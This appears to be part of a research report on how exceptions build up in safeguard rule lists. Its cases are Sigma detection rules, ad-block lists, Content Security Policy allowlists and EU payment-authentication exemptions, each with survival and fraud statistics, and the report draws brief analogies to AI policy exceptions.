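Long and Evans found that additions and removals were almost equally common in the Sigma rules. Of the edits that changed a rule's logic, 23.5% added a condition to a group joined by "and", and 24.6% removed one. The figures for Splunk's collection were 33.8% and 32.9%. But the ratio of 5.4 to 1 comes from the same Sigma edits.

The explanation is that they counted different things. Long and Evans counted changes to the structure of a rule, and a structural change can make a rule catch more, less or the same. Some invented edits to the rule about programs that copy over 1,000 files an hour, which already excepts BackupOne and SyncBox, show how the two measures can come apart:

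| Edit | Change in structure | What the rule catches |
|---|---|---|
| Add "and not on the test server" | One condition added | Less |
| Add PhotoMove to the list of exceptions | None | Less |
| Delete a condition that repeats another | One condition removed | The same |
| Replace a condition with an equivalent one | One added and one removed | The same |
| Rewrite three conditions joined by "or" as one list | Conditions removed | The same |

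Much of the maintenance in these collections is housekeeping and replacement, which add and remove conditions in similar numbers. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran first looked for narrowing by structure, but when they inspected the edits this method found on rules with no backup, most were routine upkeep, such as removing outdated syntax. So they switched to counting what each rule exempts from flagging.

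But the later study does not show that Sigma rules catch less overall than before. GPT-5 classified 3,289 Sigma edits as attempts to catch more and 2,401 as attempts to reduce false positives. A rule can cover more kinds of attack each year while its list of exceptions also grows. The 481 rules that ended up narrower did so only in the sense that their exceptions excluded more, and some may also have been expanded to detect new things.

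Sometimes the two kinds of growth cannot be separated. One Sigma rule detects sensitive programs that someone has renamed. Whenever maintainers add a program to the rule's watch list, they must also add an exception for its normal name, or every ordinary use would set off an alert. Long and Evans found that six of this rule's seven classifiable edits widened and narrowed it at the same time. The published definition can count such an edit as pure narrowing, because it counts values in the exceptions but not those in the watch list. Some of the 1,642 edits may therefore have made their rules catch more than before.

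### How accurate the counts are

To check the test, Dhananjeyan labelled a sample of 120 edits by hand, without seeing the maintainers' explanations. For 27 of them (22.5%), he could not tell from the edit alone whether the rule had become narrower. He could judge 58 of the edits that the test had classified as narrowing, and he agreed with the test on 48 of those (83%, with a margin of error from 71% to 90%).

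At that rate, about 1,360 of the 1,642 narrowing edits in the whole collection would be real. Even if all 304 withdrawals were genuine, narrowing edits would still outnumber them by about 4.5 to 1. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran estimate that the test also misses about 9% of narrowing edits. In one edit, a maintainer replaced exceptions for two named programs with a single exception for everything in a folder. The rule then excluded more, but it had fewer exceptions, so the test counted the edit as a withdrawal.

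The maintainers' notes provide a separate check because the test did not use them. Words such as "false positive", "noisy" or "legitimate" appear in the notes for 30.9% of the narrowing edits that Dhananjeyan and Kumaran could match to a single note, compared with 15.6% for withdrawals and 3.0% for other edits. Most notes are very short, so the remaining narrowing edits may have had the same purpose even though their notes lack these words.

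The imbalance is too large for errors of this size to explain, but the exact ratio is less certain. One person did all the labelling and discussed 15 of the 120 edits with an AI model. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran say a second rater would be the most valuable addition to their work.

### How long exceptions last

The ratio of additions to withdrawals does not show how long an exception stays in force. That is hard to measure because most of the exceptions were still in force when the study ended, so their final lifetimes are unknown. Leaving them out would make exceptions look shorter-lived than they are.

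Long and Evans report that when Sigma maintainers changed a rule's structure and restored it in the next logic change, the median time to restore it was 114.5 hours. This figure covers only changes that somebody reversed, so it doesn't show that people generally correct mistakes within a week.

Medical researchers have the same difficulty when patients are still alive at the end of a trial. Survival analysis, the method they developed for it, uses each case for as long as anyone observed it. Suppose that a collection has 100 exceptions and maintainers remove 10 in the first year. Of the other 90, 40 have just turned one when the study ends, so nobody knows what will happen to them next. The remaining 50 stay under observation for another year, and maintainers remove 5. The estimated chance that an exception lasts two years is then

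(90 ÷ 100) × (45 ÷ 50) = 81%

Dividing the 15 removals by all 100 exceptions would have suggested 85%, as if the 40 had all survived a second year.

Dhananjeyan and Kumaran applied this method to the 1,584 additions whose duration they could measure. Maintainers had undone 203 of them by April 2026, and the other 1,381 were still in force.

| Time since the exception was added | Estimated share still in force |
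|---|---|
| 1 month | 96.6% |
| 6 months | 93.3% |
| 1 year | 89.9% |
| 3 years | 86.7% |

About half of the removals came within six months of the exception being added, and three quarters within a year. Over the next two years, maintainers removed less than 2% of the surviving exceptions a year. At that rate, a list that keeps receiving new exceptions would grow for decades before removals caught up. Early removals may happen because the person who added the exception reconsidered. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest that later ones are rare because an exception suppresses the alerts that would prompt a review, but they did not test this explanation.

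The paper describes 86.7% as a lower bound because its method can count the removal of one exception as the removal of another. But the method can also miss removals, which would make the figure too high. It treats an addition as undone only when the number of exceptions in the rule falls back to its earlier level. If one edit adds three exceptions and a later edit removes one of them, the method records no removal. The 1,642 narrowing edits introduced 3,606 exception conditions, more than two each on average, so partial removals could matter. The figures are best read as the share of additions that nobody had fully reversed.

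### Do maintainers review the riskiest exceptions first?

An exception matters more when no other rule detects the same kind of attack. Sigma rules carry labels from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques kept by the research organisation MITRE. The rules in the study covered 329 techniques, 84 of which had only one rule. If maintainers reviewed exceptions according to possible harm, exceptions to a technique's only rule should disappear sooner than others.

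Exceptions were not removed more often from rules that were the only cover for a technique. Of the 71 exceptions on those rules, 63 (89%) were still in force, compared with 1,093 of 1,268 (86%) on other labelled rules. A statistical comparison of the two survival curves gave p = 0.49, meaning that if the type of rule made no difference, a gap at least this large would still appear by chance about half the time.

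The two groups may still differ, because the smaller one had only 8 removals. It would have had about 10 at the other group's rate and about 20 at twice that rate. The data are evidence against a strong tendency to review the riskiest exceptions first, but a mild one could easily go unnoticed. The labels add some uncertainty too, because rule authors choose them and nobody checks them systematically. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran found a rule about failed access to a Windows service database that was labeled with a quite different technique.

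### The history of one rule

One example is a Sigma rule about shadow copies, the snapshots that Windows keeps so that users can restore earlier versions of their files. Ransomware often interferes with these snapshots before it encrypts a computer, so the rule raises an alert when a program loads a particular Windows component for handling them. But backup and maintenance software loads the same component every day.

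Dhananjeyan and Kumaran traced the 27 exceptions added to this rule. For about the first 15 months, maintainers exempted individual programs by name. Then, on 31 October 2022, they exempted three whole folders in a single edit, including the two where Windows normally installs applications. From then on, no program in those three folders could set off the alert. An attacker normally needs administrator rights to put a program in the two installation folders, but one who has those rights can use any part of either.

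The maintainers knew the exception was broad. In a comment in the rule, they asked users to replace the general folder with the exact applications they run, such as their backup software. Three and a half years later the general folder was still there, and every organisation that installs the rule without reading the comment gets the broad exception.

By April 2026, 24 of the 27 exceptions were still in force. Maintainers had replaced each of the other three with a slightly different spelling of the same exception.

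### Beyond a public collection

Sigma's maintainers respond to reports from many organisations, so their rules may differ from those of any single organisation. A company that installs a Sigma rule may delete the rule's exceptions or add many more. The study also leaves out exceptions kept in separate files that apply to many rules at once, which Sigma has supported since August 2024. These exceptions may not appear in the histories of individual rules.

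Evidence from rules in daily use suggests that they face similar pressure. Vermeer, van Eeten and Gañán (2022), in *Ruling the Rules*, studied 130,000 rules at a company that monitors hundreds of customers' networks. About 23% of the rules had a change to what they detect while in use, and one of the two main reasons was to cut alerts by making rules more specific. Just 0.5% of the rules produced more than 80% of the alerts. But the company edited only the rules it had written itself, and filtered alerts from purchased rules by other means. In a system like this, counting only the exceptions written into the rules would miss many of the ones that matter.

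The same method could be used to study AI safeguards, but the Sigma figures don't show how quickly a written AI policy gains exceptions or how long they last. A company could count the exceptions added and withdrawn across past versions of its policy, including single items added to a list. For a Sigma rule, the version history is enough to establish what the rule ignores, because its text determines which log records trigger it. The effect of a written policy depends more on the AI model that applies it. A new model may apply an old exception more broadly than the last one did, even if the wording hasn't changed, so the company would need to retest its existing exceptions whenever it changed the model.

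### What it would take to satisfy an exception

A long-lived exception does little harm if it is too hard for attackers to qualify for. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran narrowed their claims in response to this objection from another researcher.

The researchers first found that 98.9% of the exceptions depend on something an attacker can influence. This figure was too broad to be useful because it ignored how difficult the influence would be, so they sorted the 5,336 file and folder names in the exceptions by the access an attacker would need.

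| What the exception names | Share | Special privileges needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Only a file name or the end of a path | 58.2% | No |
| A place where ordinary users can save files | 5.9% | No |
| A protected system location | 33.0% | Yes |
| Something else | 2.9% | Varies |

The first two rows make up the 64.1% that a program without special privileges could satisfy. Of the names in protected locations, 40% cover a whole folder or a similarly broad pattern. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran decide which exceptions to review first by considering both how broad each one is and what access it requires.

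The 64.1% is probably somewhat too high for complete exceptions, because it is based on each name in isolation. In the shadow-copy rule, many exceptions name a program but also require it to be in the protected Windows folder, so the whole exception is not easy to satisfy even though the name alone looks easy.

Some maintainers tighten exceptions without being asked. In one edit, a maintainer revised five exceptions that identified programs, such as web browsers, only by name. Three now give the program's full file path, and the maintainer deleted the other two.

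Dhananjeyan and Kumaran did not observe any attackers, so their figures show how many exceptions someone could use, not whether anyone has. In *You Cannot Escape Me*, Uetz, Herzog and colleagues (2023) fully or partly evaded 129 of 292 Sigma rules on a test computer. They did this by rewording commands and were not looking for exceptions.

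## Whether other rule lists grow the same way

Ad blockers, websites, programming tools and Android phones all depend on lists of rules that people have edited for years, and most of these lists have grown. But some of the new rules are prohibitions, which make a safeguard stricter, so the total number of rules is of little use unless exceptions are counted separately.

### EasyList

EasyList is the most popular list for blocking online advertising. *Who Filters the Filters* (Snyder, Vastel and Livshits, 2018, later updated) traced nine years of its history. Contributors added 124,615 rules and removed 52,146, or 2.4 additions for every removal. Part of the increase came in 2013, when EasyList absorbed another popular list.

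In February 2019 EasyList had 71,217 rules. Of these, 33,703 blocked requests for files, 31,389 hid parts of a page, and 6,125 (8.6%) were exceptions. Since more than 90% of the rules were prohibitions, the list's growth is mainly evidence that people rarely clean up rules of any kind. Half of the rules that contributors removed had been on the list for more than 3.8 years. That figure leaves out every rule still in place, so typical lifetimes are probably longer.

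Snyder and colleagues used a crawler to visit 10,000 websites every day for 74 days in 2018 to see which rules were used. They recorded each request for a file and later checked which rules it matched, leaving out rules that only hide parts of a page. Of the remaining rules, 90.16% never matched a request. Some of these may still be useful, since the crawler opened at most four pages per site on each visit and did not log in.

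The 90% figure combines blocking rules and exceptions, but the consequences differ when they go out of date. A blocking rule that no longer matches anything wastes time. An iPhone X took 7.4 seconds to prepare a list of 40,000 rules, compared with 0.24 seconds for 1,000. An exception that no longer matches anything lets nothing through, but it takes effect again as soon as something matches it.

Two measurements of how often EasyList's exceptions apply differ widely. In one test on 10,000 sites, Snyder and colleagues counted 30,149 blocked requests and 11,905 that matched an exception. In *Understanding the Privacy Implications of Adblock Plus's Acceptable Ads* (2021), Zafar, Sabir and colleagues visited 10,000 popular sites and counted 314,649 blocked requests and 255 that would have been blocked without an exception.

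Different counting methods probably explain part of the difference. The software that Snyder and colleagues tested checked exceptions before blocking rules, so the 11,905 may include many requests that no rule would have blocked. Zafar and colleagues counted an exception only when a blocking rule also matched. Their copy of EasyList also had fewer exceptions, 2,393 instead of 6,125. Maintainers may have removed some, but the two teams used different copies of the list and may have counted its exceptions differently.

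A figure as low as 255 would fit the way these exceptions arise. *Blocked or Broken?* (Smith, Livshits and colleagues, 2022) explains that maintainers cannot test a new rule on the whole web before releasing it. Users therefore find out which pages it breaks and report them. In one case, a page stopped working because its script had the same file name as a popular analytics script. The maintainers added an exception that allowed only that file on that site.

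Ad-blocker users can notice when the software misses an ad as well as when it blocks something it shouldn't, so maintainers hear about both kinds of error, which maintainers of security rules rarely do. This difference may help explain why exceptions are such a small part of EasyList, and it fits the prediction that exceptions accumulate fastest where missed harm is hardest to see.

### Acceptable Ads

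The browser extension Adblock Plus combines EasyList with a second list made up almost entirely of exceptions. Its owner, eyeo, introduced this second list in 2011 for "Acceptable Ads", which must meet a standard for size, placement and labelling. The exceptions apply unless the user turns them off. Companies that gain more than 10 million extra ad views a month pay a fee. The people who benefit from an exception therefore ask for it, and eyeo can earn money by agreeing.

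*Measuring the Impact and Perception of Acceptable Advertisements* (Walls, Kilmer and colleagues, 2015) examined every version of eyeo's Acceptable Ads exception list from October 2011 to April 2015. The list grew from 9 entries to 5,936, as eyeo added 8,808 and removed 2,872. Each edit counts as a removal and an addition, so eyeo withdrew fewer entries outright than the removal total suggests. Walls and colleagues found 35 duplicates and at least eight malformed entries, and recommended that eyeo create a process for retiring old entries. They also found 61 cases in which eyeo had added exceptions without the usual public notice.

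The Acceptable Ads list roughly doubled over the next five years. Zafar and colleagues' 2020 data included about 11,800 of its exceptions. Google alone accounted for a third of the domains the list allowed (Zafar and Das, 2020, *Evolution of Adblock Plus's Acceptable Ads*).

The number of entries is a poor guide to how much the list lets through. In June 2013, a single update added 1,262 entries for Google's search ads, many of which repeated the same permission for Google's addresses in different countries. By contrast, Walls and colleagues found 156 entries that applied to any website. Another handful covered about 2.7 million parked domains, unused web addresses that their owners fill with advertising.

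In the 2020 crawl, only about 1% of the exceptions in Adblock Plus's default setup matched anything. Yet exceptions unblocked 95,722 requests when the Acceptable Ads list was added to EasyList, up from 255 with EasyList alone. The larger figure is about 30% of the requests that EasyList's blocking rules matched. A maintainer could have deleted thousands of the unmatched exceptions without changing what users of the crawled sites saw.

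Not all of these requests were for ads. Zafar and colleagues repeated the test with EasyPrivacy, a separate list that blocks online tracking. Exceptions let through 895 requests without the Acceptable Ads list and 78,562 with it. The most active exception allowed a one-pixel image that advertisers use to track people. Walls and colleagues found that many of the exceptions that applied on any site existed to measure whether an ad had led to a purchase, so some of this was deliberate. But a user who installed a list to block tracking would not expect a list of acceptable ads to override it.

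NC State's *Study Finds Flaws in Tools Used to Enforce Online Ad Standards* (2025) reports that 991 of 10,000 popular exempted sites showed at least one ad that broke the standard, most often because the ad was too large or covered part of the page. The researchers blamed exceptions that were too general, such as those that did not enforce size limits. They acknowledged that some advertisers may not have known they were breaking the standard, so the count may include unintentional violations. eyeo's *Guide to Ad Filtering* (2026) still describes the standard as filtering out ads that do not comply.

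Narrower exceptions helped. Under the researchers' rewritten rules, 32% of the 991 sites would have met the standard, but those rules also blocked slightly more of the ads that complied.

In *Sheep's clothing, wolfish impact*, Roongta, Jose and colleagues (2025) compared Adblock Plus on its default settings with no ad blocker. They collected ads in the United States and Germany and used an AI model to identify problematic ones, such as ads with deceptive claims or content unsuitable for children. Adblock Plus users received 13.6% more problematic ads than those without a blocker, and the figure for simulated under-age users was 21.8%. Advertising exchanges on the exception list were more likely to supply such ads.

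This is unusually direct evidence on whether exceptions can leave people worse off, because the comparison includes having no safeguard, but it concerns only one kind of harm. The Acceptable Ads standard regulates only an ad's form, so an ad with deceptive content can fully comply. Roongta and colleagues suggest that strict rules on appearance may put off better advertisers and leave more room for worse ones. If so, the exception favors ads that are harmful in a way its conditions don't cover.

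Acceptable Ads also removes exceptions, and Zafar and colleagues found that they didn't last as long as blocking rules. They cite a 2017 edit that withdrew an exception for parked domains owned by Uniregistry. In 2015, Walls and colleagues had found that this exception covered more than 1.2 million addresses. But maintainers of the Sigma security rules rarely withdrew an exception after its first year. Business agreements may explain the difference, since they can end and both parties have reason to notice when they do.

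### Website script allowlists

Web pages often load programs, called scripts, from other sites. If attackers can insert their own script, it may steal data or act in the user's name. Content Security Policy is a browser feature that lets a site list the sources scripts may run from and blocks all others. Each listed source is an exception to a general ban. The policy is a second line of defence, so a weak policy matters only when the site has another flaw that lets an attacker insert content.

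In *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!*, Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and colleagues (2016) searched Google's index of about 100 billion pages and found 26,011 distinct Content Security Policies. An attacker could have bypassed 94.72% of them. Most failed because of a general setting, such as one that allowed scripts from anywhere, and 90.63% of all policies had a setting of this kind. About half of the stricter policies also failed. The researchers got these figures by analyzing the policies, not by observing attacks.

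In 75.81% of the policies, the list of allowed sources alone permitted a bypass. Site owners usually allow a whole domain because they need one file from it. But a large domain may hold thousands of files, and some can run instructions that an outsider supplies. The site owner did not write those files and may not know they exist. Of the 15 domains that policies allowed most often, 14 hosted something unsafe. Many sites shared the same gaps because they allowed the same domains.

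In *Complex Security Policy?* (2020), Roth, Barron and colleagues used the Internet Archive to follow 10,000 prominent sites from 2012 to 2018. Use of Content Security Policy grew from 8 sites before 2014 to 1,032 in the last month of the study. But 1,233 sites had enforced a policy at some point, so about 200 had stopped. Of the 449 sites that tested restrictions on content without enforcing them, 251 never went on to enforce any policy. Other sites updated their allowlists for months before giving up.

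*Deployed CSP Analysis*, a set of notes on research into these policies, describes Airbnb as an early adopter that made significant efforts but often had to effectively disable its policies for long periods. This partly contradicts the idea that exceptions keep a safeguard in use. Site owners could add as many exceptions as they liked, but keeping the list up to date became a reason to abandon it.

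Roth and colleagues also found that more than 13% of the sites that tried to restrict scripts had allowed a domain that had expired, contained an obvious typo or led to a private network address. An expired domain is a clear case of policy drift, because the site's rules still allow scripts from it no matter who buys it.

The closest counterpart in AI safeguards is a list of websites that an AI agent may contact. Listing a whole site lets the agent reach everything on it, including material that strangers have posted, and someone has to review the list whenever a site changes owners. The 94.72% figure does not apply to these lists, because it depends on how browsers run scripts.

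### Silenced warnings and phone permissions

Programmers use tools that check their code for likely mistakes. When a warning seems wrong or unimportant, they can silence it by adding a comment that creates an exception for that line or file. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings*, found that the number of these suppressions tended to rise over a project's life and that about half of them silenced nothing. Such a suppression may still hide a warning later if someone makes a real mistake in the same place.

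Android's access policy bans everything a program might do unless a rule allows it, so each "allow" rule resembles an exception. In *An Historical Analysis of the SEAndroid Policy Evolution*, Im, Chen and Wallach (2018) broke these rules into their simplest parts and found that the policy's complexity had grown exponentially.

They also linked changes in the policy to events such as Stagefright, a group of serious flaws in Android's media software that became public in 2015. Google later split that software into several programs, each with fewer permissions. This kind of change makes the policy longer but reduces what an attacker gains by taking over any one program. It also fits the prediction that people tighten exceptions after incidents.

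### Which lists shrank, and how

| List | What grew | What people removed | Whether anyone measured abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| EasyList | All rules, by about 72,000 in nine years | 52,146 rules, compared with 124,615 added | Snyder and colleagues measured evasion of blocking rules, but not misuse of exceptions |
| Acceptable Ads | Exceptions, from 9 in 2011 to about 11,800 in 2020 | 2,872 entries by April 2015, including old versions of edited ones | In part: 991 of 10,000 exempted sites broke the standard, knowingly or not |
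| Content Security Policy | Sites enforcing a policy, from 8 before 2014 to 1,032 in 2018 | About 200 sites stopped enforcing their policies | No: Weichselbaum and colleagues measured whether a bypass was possible |
| Suppressed code warnings | Suppressions within a project | Fewer than programmers added | No: Hu and colleagues studied what suppressions could hide |
| Android access policy | Complexity of the whole policy | Some permissions, after security flaws | No |

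Acceptable Ads is the only case with a long record that counts just exceptions, and it shows the same imbalance as the Sigma rules. The other cases support the weaker conclusion that people add entries to rule lists more readily than they remove them.

Shortening a list of exceptions doesn't always make it stricter. Walls and colleagues noticed that many individual exceptions for Google's search ads had become unnecessary because eyeo had added one that covered nearly every website. Deleting the old entries would have shortened the list without blocking any more ads. Similarly, a company that replaces 20 detailed exceptions in an AI policy with "legitimate professional use" shortens the policy but probably allows more.

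As an alternative to the allowlist, Weichselbaum and colleagues recommended that a site attach a fresh, unguessable code to each of its own scripts whenever it sends a page. The browser then runs only scripts that carry the code, so the site's owner no longer has to decide which domains to trust. This makes it hard for attackers to run their own scripts, without requiring honest users to obtain anything. The researchers adopted the method in one popular application.

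Ad-blocking rules can also be designed to be short-lived. *AutoFR* (Le, Elmalaki and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that writes new blocking rules for a website in under two minutes. It tries possible rules, checks which ads disappear and whether the page still looks right, and keeps the rules that do best. Across thousands of sites, its rules blocked 86% of ads, compared with 87% for EasyList, and caused about as much visible damage to pages. With such a program, maintainers could replace an outdated rule instead of patching it with exceptions.

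Snyder and colleagues found a way to set rarely used rules aside without deleting them. Their version of Adblock Plus checked each request against 3,259 common rules before sending it, then checked the remaining 36,000 or so in the background. Whenever a background rule matched, the software moved it to the common set. Across 10,000 sites, the software moved 186 rules this way and let through only 138 requests that the full list would have blocked immediately. When the researchers dropped the uncommon rules, the browser contacted nearly 18,000 more outside parties.

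Accumulation is therefore avoidable in at least some systems, and none of these three methods relies on a maintainer remembering to review old entries. A program that rewrites ad-blocking rules can check within minutes whether an ad has disappeared and whether the page still works. The operator of an AI safeguard can also quickly measure how many harmless requests a new policy refuses, but may have only a small set of test cases for measuring how much harm it allows. In that case, automatic rewriting could remove unused exceptions but keep those most useful to attackers.

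## Fraud rates under payment exemptions

Payment firms can often count the fraud their safeguards miss, because customers who lose money usually report it. European law also requires these firms to record fraud separately for each exemption from strong customer authentication, their main safeguard. These figures show how much fraud occurs under each exemption, but not how much of it the exemption causes.

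### The rule and its exemptions

Strong customer authentication means checking a payer's identity with at least two of three kinds of evidence: something the payer knows (such as a password), something the payer has (such as a phone) and something the payer is (such as a fingerprint). Someone with only a stolen card number should therefore fail the check. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), which has applied since September 2019, sets out the details. Each successful check produces a code that works only once. For a remote payment, usually one made online, the code works only for the amount and payee that the payer agreed to.

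A payment firm may skip the check in these cases:

| Exemption | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Contactless payment in a shop | Up to €50, as long as contactless payments since the last check total no more than €150 or number no more than five |
| Low-value remote payment | Up to €30, with similar limits of €100 or five payments |
| Transport and parking | The payer uses an unattended machine to pay a fare or parking fee |
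| Trusted beneficiary | The payee is on a list that the payer created, and the payer must pass the check to create or change the list |
| Recurring payment | The same amount goes to the same payee each time, and the payer passed the check for the first payment |
| Transfer to oneself | Both accounts belong to the same person or company, at the same firm |
| Secure corporate process | A business pays through a dedicated system that the authorities accept as at least equally secure |
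| Low assessed risk | A remote payment of up to €500 shows no warning signs, and the firm's own fraud rate is low enough |

Most of these exemptions apply only if the firm keeps monitoring payments for fraud, so a firm that also stopped monitoring exempt payments would remove a second safeguard.

Some exemptions are much harder for a thief to exploit than others. Anyone who finds a lost card can make contactless payments, but only up to €250 at most before reaching the limits. A thief can exploit a trusted-beneficiary list only by already being on it or by getting the payer to pass the check for adding them. Exploiting a secure corporate process is harder still, because the thief would have to get into a company's payment system.

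The payment exemptions are still those of 2018. Adding one requires an amendment to the regulation, whereas a maintainer of the Sigma security rules can add an exception in minutes. Firms haven't used the exemptions much more over time either. The share of European card payments made without authentication, for any reason, rose from 33% to 36% by value between the first half of 2022 and the second half of 2024, but fell from 62% to 60% by number. Most payments go through without authentication mainly because people tap their cards in shops.

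### Fraud by exemption

The European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank collect payment fraud figures from firms in the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Their *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* covers 2022 to 2024. In 2024, fraud made up 0.033% of the value of all card payments, or 33 cents in every €1,000. For remote card payments without authentication, the rate ranged from 0.01% to 0.17%, depending on why the firm had skipped the check.

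The table shows fraud as a percentage of the value of remote card payments in each half-year.

| Reason for skipping the check | Early 2022 | Late 2022 | Early 2023 | Late 2023 | Early 2024 | Late 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low value | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Trusted beneficiary | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Recurring payment | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
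| Secure corporate process | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Low assessed risk | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Started by the seller (outside the rule) | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Other (mostly reported as outside the rule) | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.16 |

Most of these rates are well above 0.033%, and the EBA and ECB suggest that fraudsters may be targeting payments that could fall under common exemptions. The EBA (2025) was more definite in its press release, stating that new types of fraud often target exempt payments or trick users into authenticating fraudulent ones.

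The 0.033% fraud rate is a poor benchmark for remote payments because it includes purchases in shops, where fraud is much rarer. In 2024, the rate was 0.091% for all remote card payments and 0.007% for other card payments. Payments that firms exempted as low-risk had fraud rates about equal to or slightly below the remote average. Rates were slightly above that average for low-value payments and clearly above it for recurring payments, even though the payer has to authenticate the first payment in a series. Payments to trusted beneficiaries and through secure corporate processes had rates much below the average.

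For remote card payments, the fraud rate for trusted beneficiaries fell by about 90% in two years. If attackers were steadily learning to exploit the exemption, the rate would be expected to rise. For card payments at physical terminals, it did rise, from 0.00% to 0.03% over the three years. For bank transfers, the rate for trusted beneficiaries was 0.004% in 2024, compared with 0.001% for all transfers. The EBA and ECB do not explain the fall for remote cards, which may reflect better protection or changes in how a few firms used or reported the exemption. The EBA and ECB warn that three years is a short period for judging trends and that some firms have misclassified payments.

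Contactless payments show that a very broad exemption can have little fraud. They made up about 79% of the unauthenticated card payments at physical terminals in 2024, yet fraud never exceeded 0.01% of their value in any half-year. Remote low-value payments have a tighter limit, €30 rather than €50, but about ten times as much fraud, so the limit cannot be the whole explanation. A thief needs the card itself to make a contactless payment and can use it only a few times before a check. Card numbers are easier to steal in bulk, and theft of card details accounted for 56% of remote card fraud by value in 2024.

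These results partly support the prediction that attacks concentrate in the exceptions that are easiest for attackers to use. Secure corporate processes fit the prediction, since they are hard for attackers to use and have little fraud. Contactless payments are easy to use, but each stolen card yields too little to attract much organised fraud. Limiting how much an attacker can gain can therefore protect an exception that is easy to use.

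### Payments outside the rule

The highest fraud rate in 2024, 0.17%, matches the "other" category rather than any exemption. That category consists mainly of payments that firms reported as outside the rule altogether. These payments were never subject to the requirement that an exemption lifts, so they do not have to meet the conditions attached to exemptions.

Several kinds of payment fall outside:

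- Some payments start with the seller, without any action by the payer at the time. The payer must authenticate when first giving the seller permission to take such payments.
- Mail and telephone orders do not count as electronic payments for this purpose.
- If one of the two payment firms is outside the EEA, the law may not require the check.

Seller-initiated payments made up 22% of unauthenticated remote card payments in 2024, by number. Firms placed another 26% outside the rule for other reasons, so nearly half of these payments did not use an exemption. The exemption for payments assessed as low risk accounted for 29%.

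The EBA and ECB consider the 26% high, given the EBA's earlier clarification that ordinary card payments are electronic payments that the payer initiates through the seller, so firms cannot treat them as outside the rule. Both regulators want further investigation into whether firms applied the rule correctly. Some of the 26% may be ordinary online purchases that should have had either a check or a valid exemption. Others may be genuine telephone orders that firms reported under the wrong heading.

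A firm that finds an exemption's conditions inconvenient can instead decide that the rule does not cover the payment. Anyone who counts exceptions will miss that decision, because it will not appear on any list of exemptions. An AI company could do much the same by classifying a product as internal, which would leave it outside the policy that its safeguards enforce.

### Why a gap in fraud rates is not an effect

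Within the EEA, card payments without authentication had twice the fraud rate of those with it in 2024. Firms do not choose at random which payments to check, so the two groups would probably have different fraud rates even if authentication had no effect. The difference therefore does not show that authentication halves fraud.

The mixture of shop and online purchases could produce such a gap on its own. Suppose that authentication had no effect, and that fraud was 0.091% of the value of remote payments and 0.007% of the rest. Suppose also that remote payments made up half the value of unauthenticated payments but only a fifth of the value of authenticated ones. The fraud rates would then be:

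without authentication: 0.50 × 0.091% + 0.50 × 0.007% ≈ 0.049%

with authentication: 0.20 × 0.091% + 0.80 × 0.007% ≈ 0.024%

That is a twofold gap even though there is no effect. The two shares are invented, but the published comparison does combine shop and online payments.

When the seller's payment firm was outside the EEA, the fraud rate on cards was 17 times the rate for domestic payments. The EBA and ECB suggest that the lack of mandatory authentication may be one reason. But cross-border payments within the EEA also tend to have more fraud than domestic ones, although the same rule covers both, so something else about cross-border payments must attract fraud or make it harder to stop. The regulators mention weak cooperation between firms in different countries.

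Bank transfers show the selection problem most clearly because the gap is reversed, with authenticated transfers having a higher fraud rate than exempt ones. The EBA and ECB explain that firms tend to authenticate larger and riskier transfers, while many exempt transfers go between a customer's own accounts or through secure corporate systems, where fraud is unlikely. Exempt transfers through these corporate systems had a fraud rate of about 0.0001%.

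The regulators use selection to explain the transfer figures but treat the card figures as evidence that authentication works. They should consider selection in both cases. Still, there is good reason to expect authentication to reduce card fraud. Most card fraudsters initiate the payment themselves, often with stolen details, and a second check can stop someone who has only the card number. With transfers, the fraudster more often persuades the victim to send the money, and the check is little help because the real customer passes it. Such manipulation accounted for 74% of transfer fraud by value in 2024, up from 65% a year earlier. Removing every exemption from bank transfers would not prevent most of this fraud.

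A payment firm is allowed to authenticate payments that qualify for an exemption. It could therefore measure the exemption's effect on fraud directly, by authenticating a random sample of these payments and comparing their fraud rate with that of the rest. The official figures include no such experiment. They also leave out the sales that sellers lose when customers give up at the authentication step, so they are not enough to judge whether an exemption is worth having.

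### An exemption that limits itself

The exemption for low assessed risk is unusual because a firm loses the right to use it when fraud rises. The law calls the process transaction risk analysis. A payment qualifies only if it meets three conditions:

1. The firm's fraud rate for that type of payment is no higher than the reference rate for the amount involved.
2. The amount is no higher than the corresponding limit.
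3. A real-time analysis finds no warning signs, such as unusual spending, malware, an unexpected location or a known fraud pattern.

The limits become stricter as the amount grows:

| Payment of up to | Highest fraud rate allowed for remote card payments | Highest fraud rate allowed for remote transfers |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

A firm calculates its fraud rate over 90 days by dividing the value of fraudulent remote payments by the value of all remote payments of that type. If the rate exceeds the reference rate, the firm must immediately tell the authorities and explain how it will lower the rate. If the rate stays above the reference rate for two consecutive quarters, the firm must stop using the exemption for that range of amounts. It can start again after one quarter at or below the reference rate, once it has notified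 the authorities and given them evidence. An auditor must review the method and the reported rates at least once a year. The auditor must be external in the first year and at least every three years after that.

The calculation combines authenticated payments with exempt ones, which can hide a weak exemption. Suppose a firm authenticates 90% of its remote card payments by value, and 0.02% of that value is fraudulent. The other 10% is exempt, with a fraud rate of 0.30%. The firm's overall rate is

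0.90 × 0.02% + 0.10 × 0.30% = 0.048%

The firm's overall fraud rate is below 0.06%, so the firm may keep exempting payments of up to €250, even though its exempt payments have 15 times as much fraud as the others. The firm must also record fraud separately for each exemption and show the figures to the authorities on request, but those figures do not trigger suspension of the exemption.

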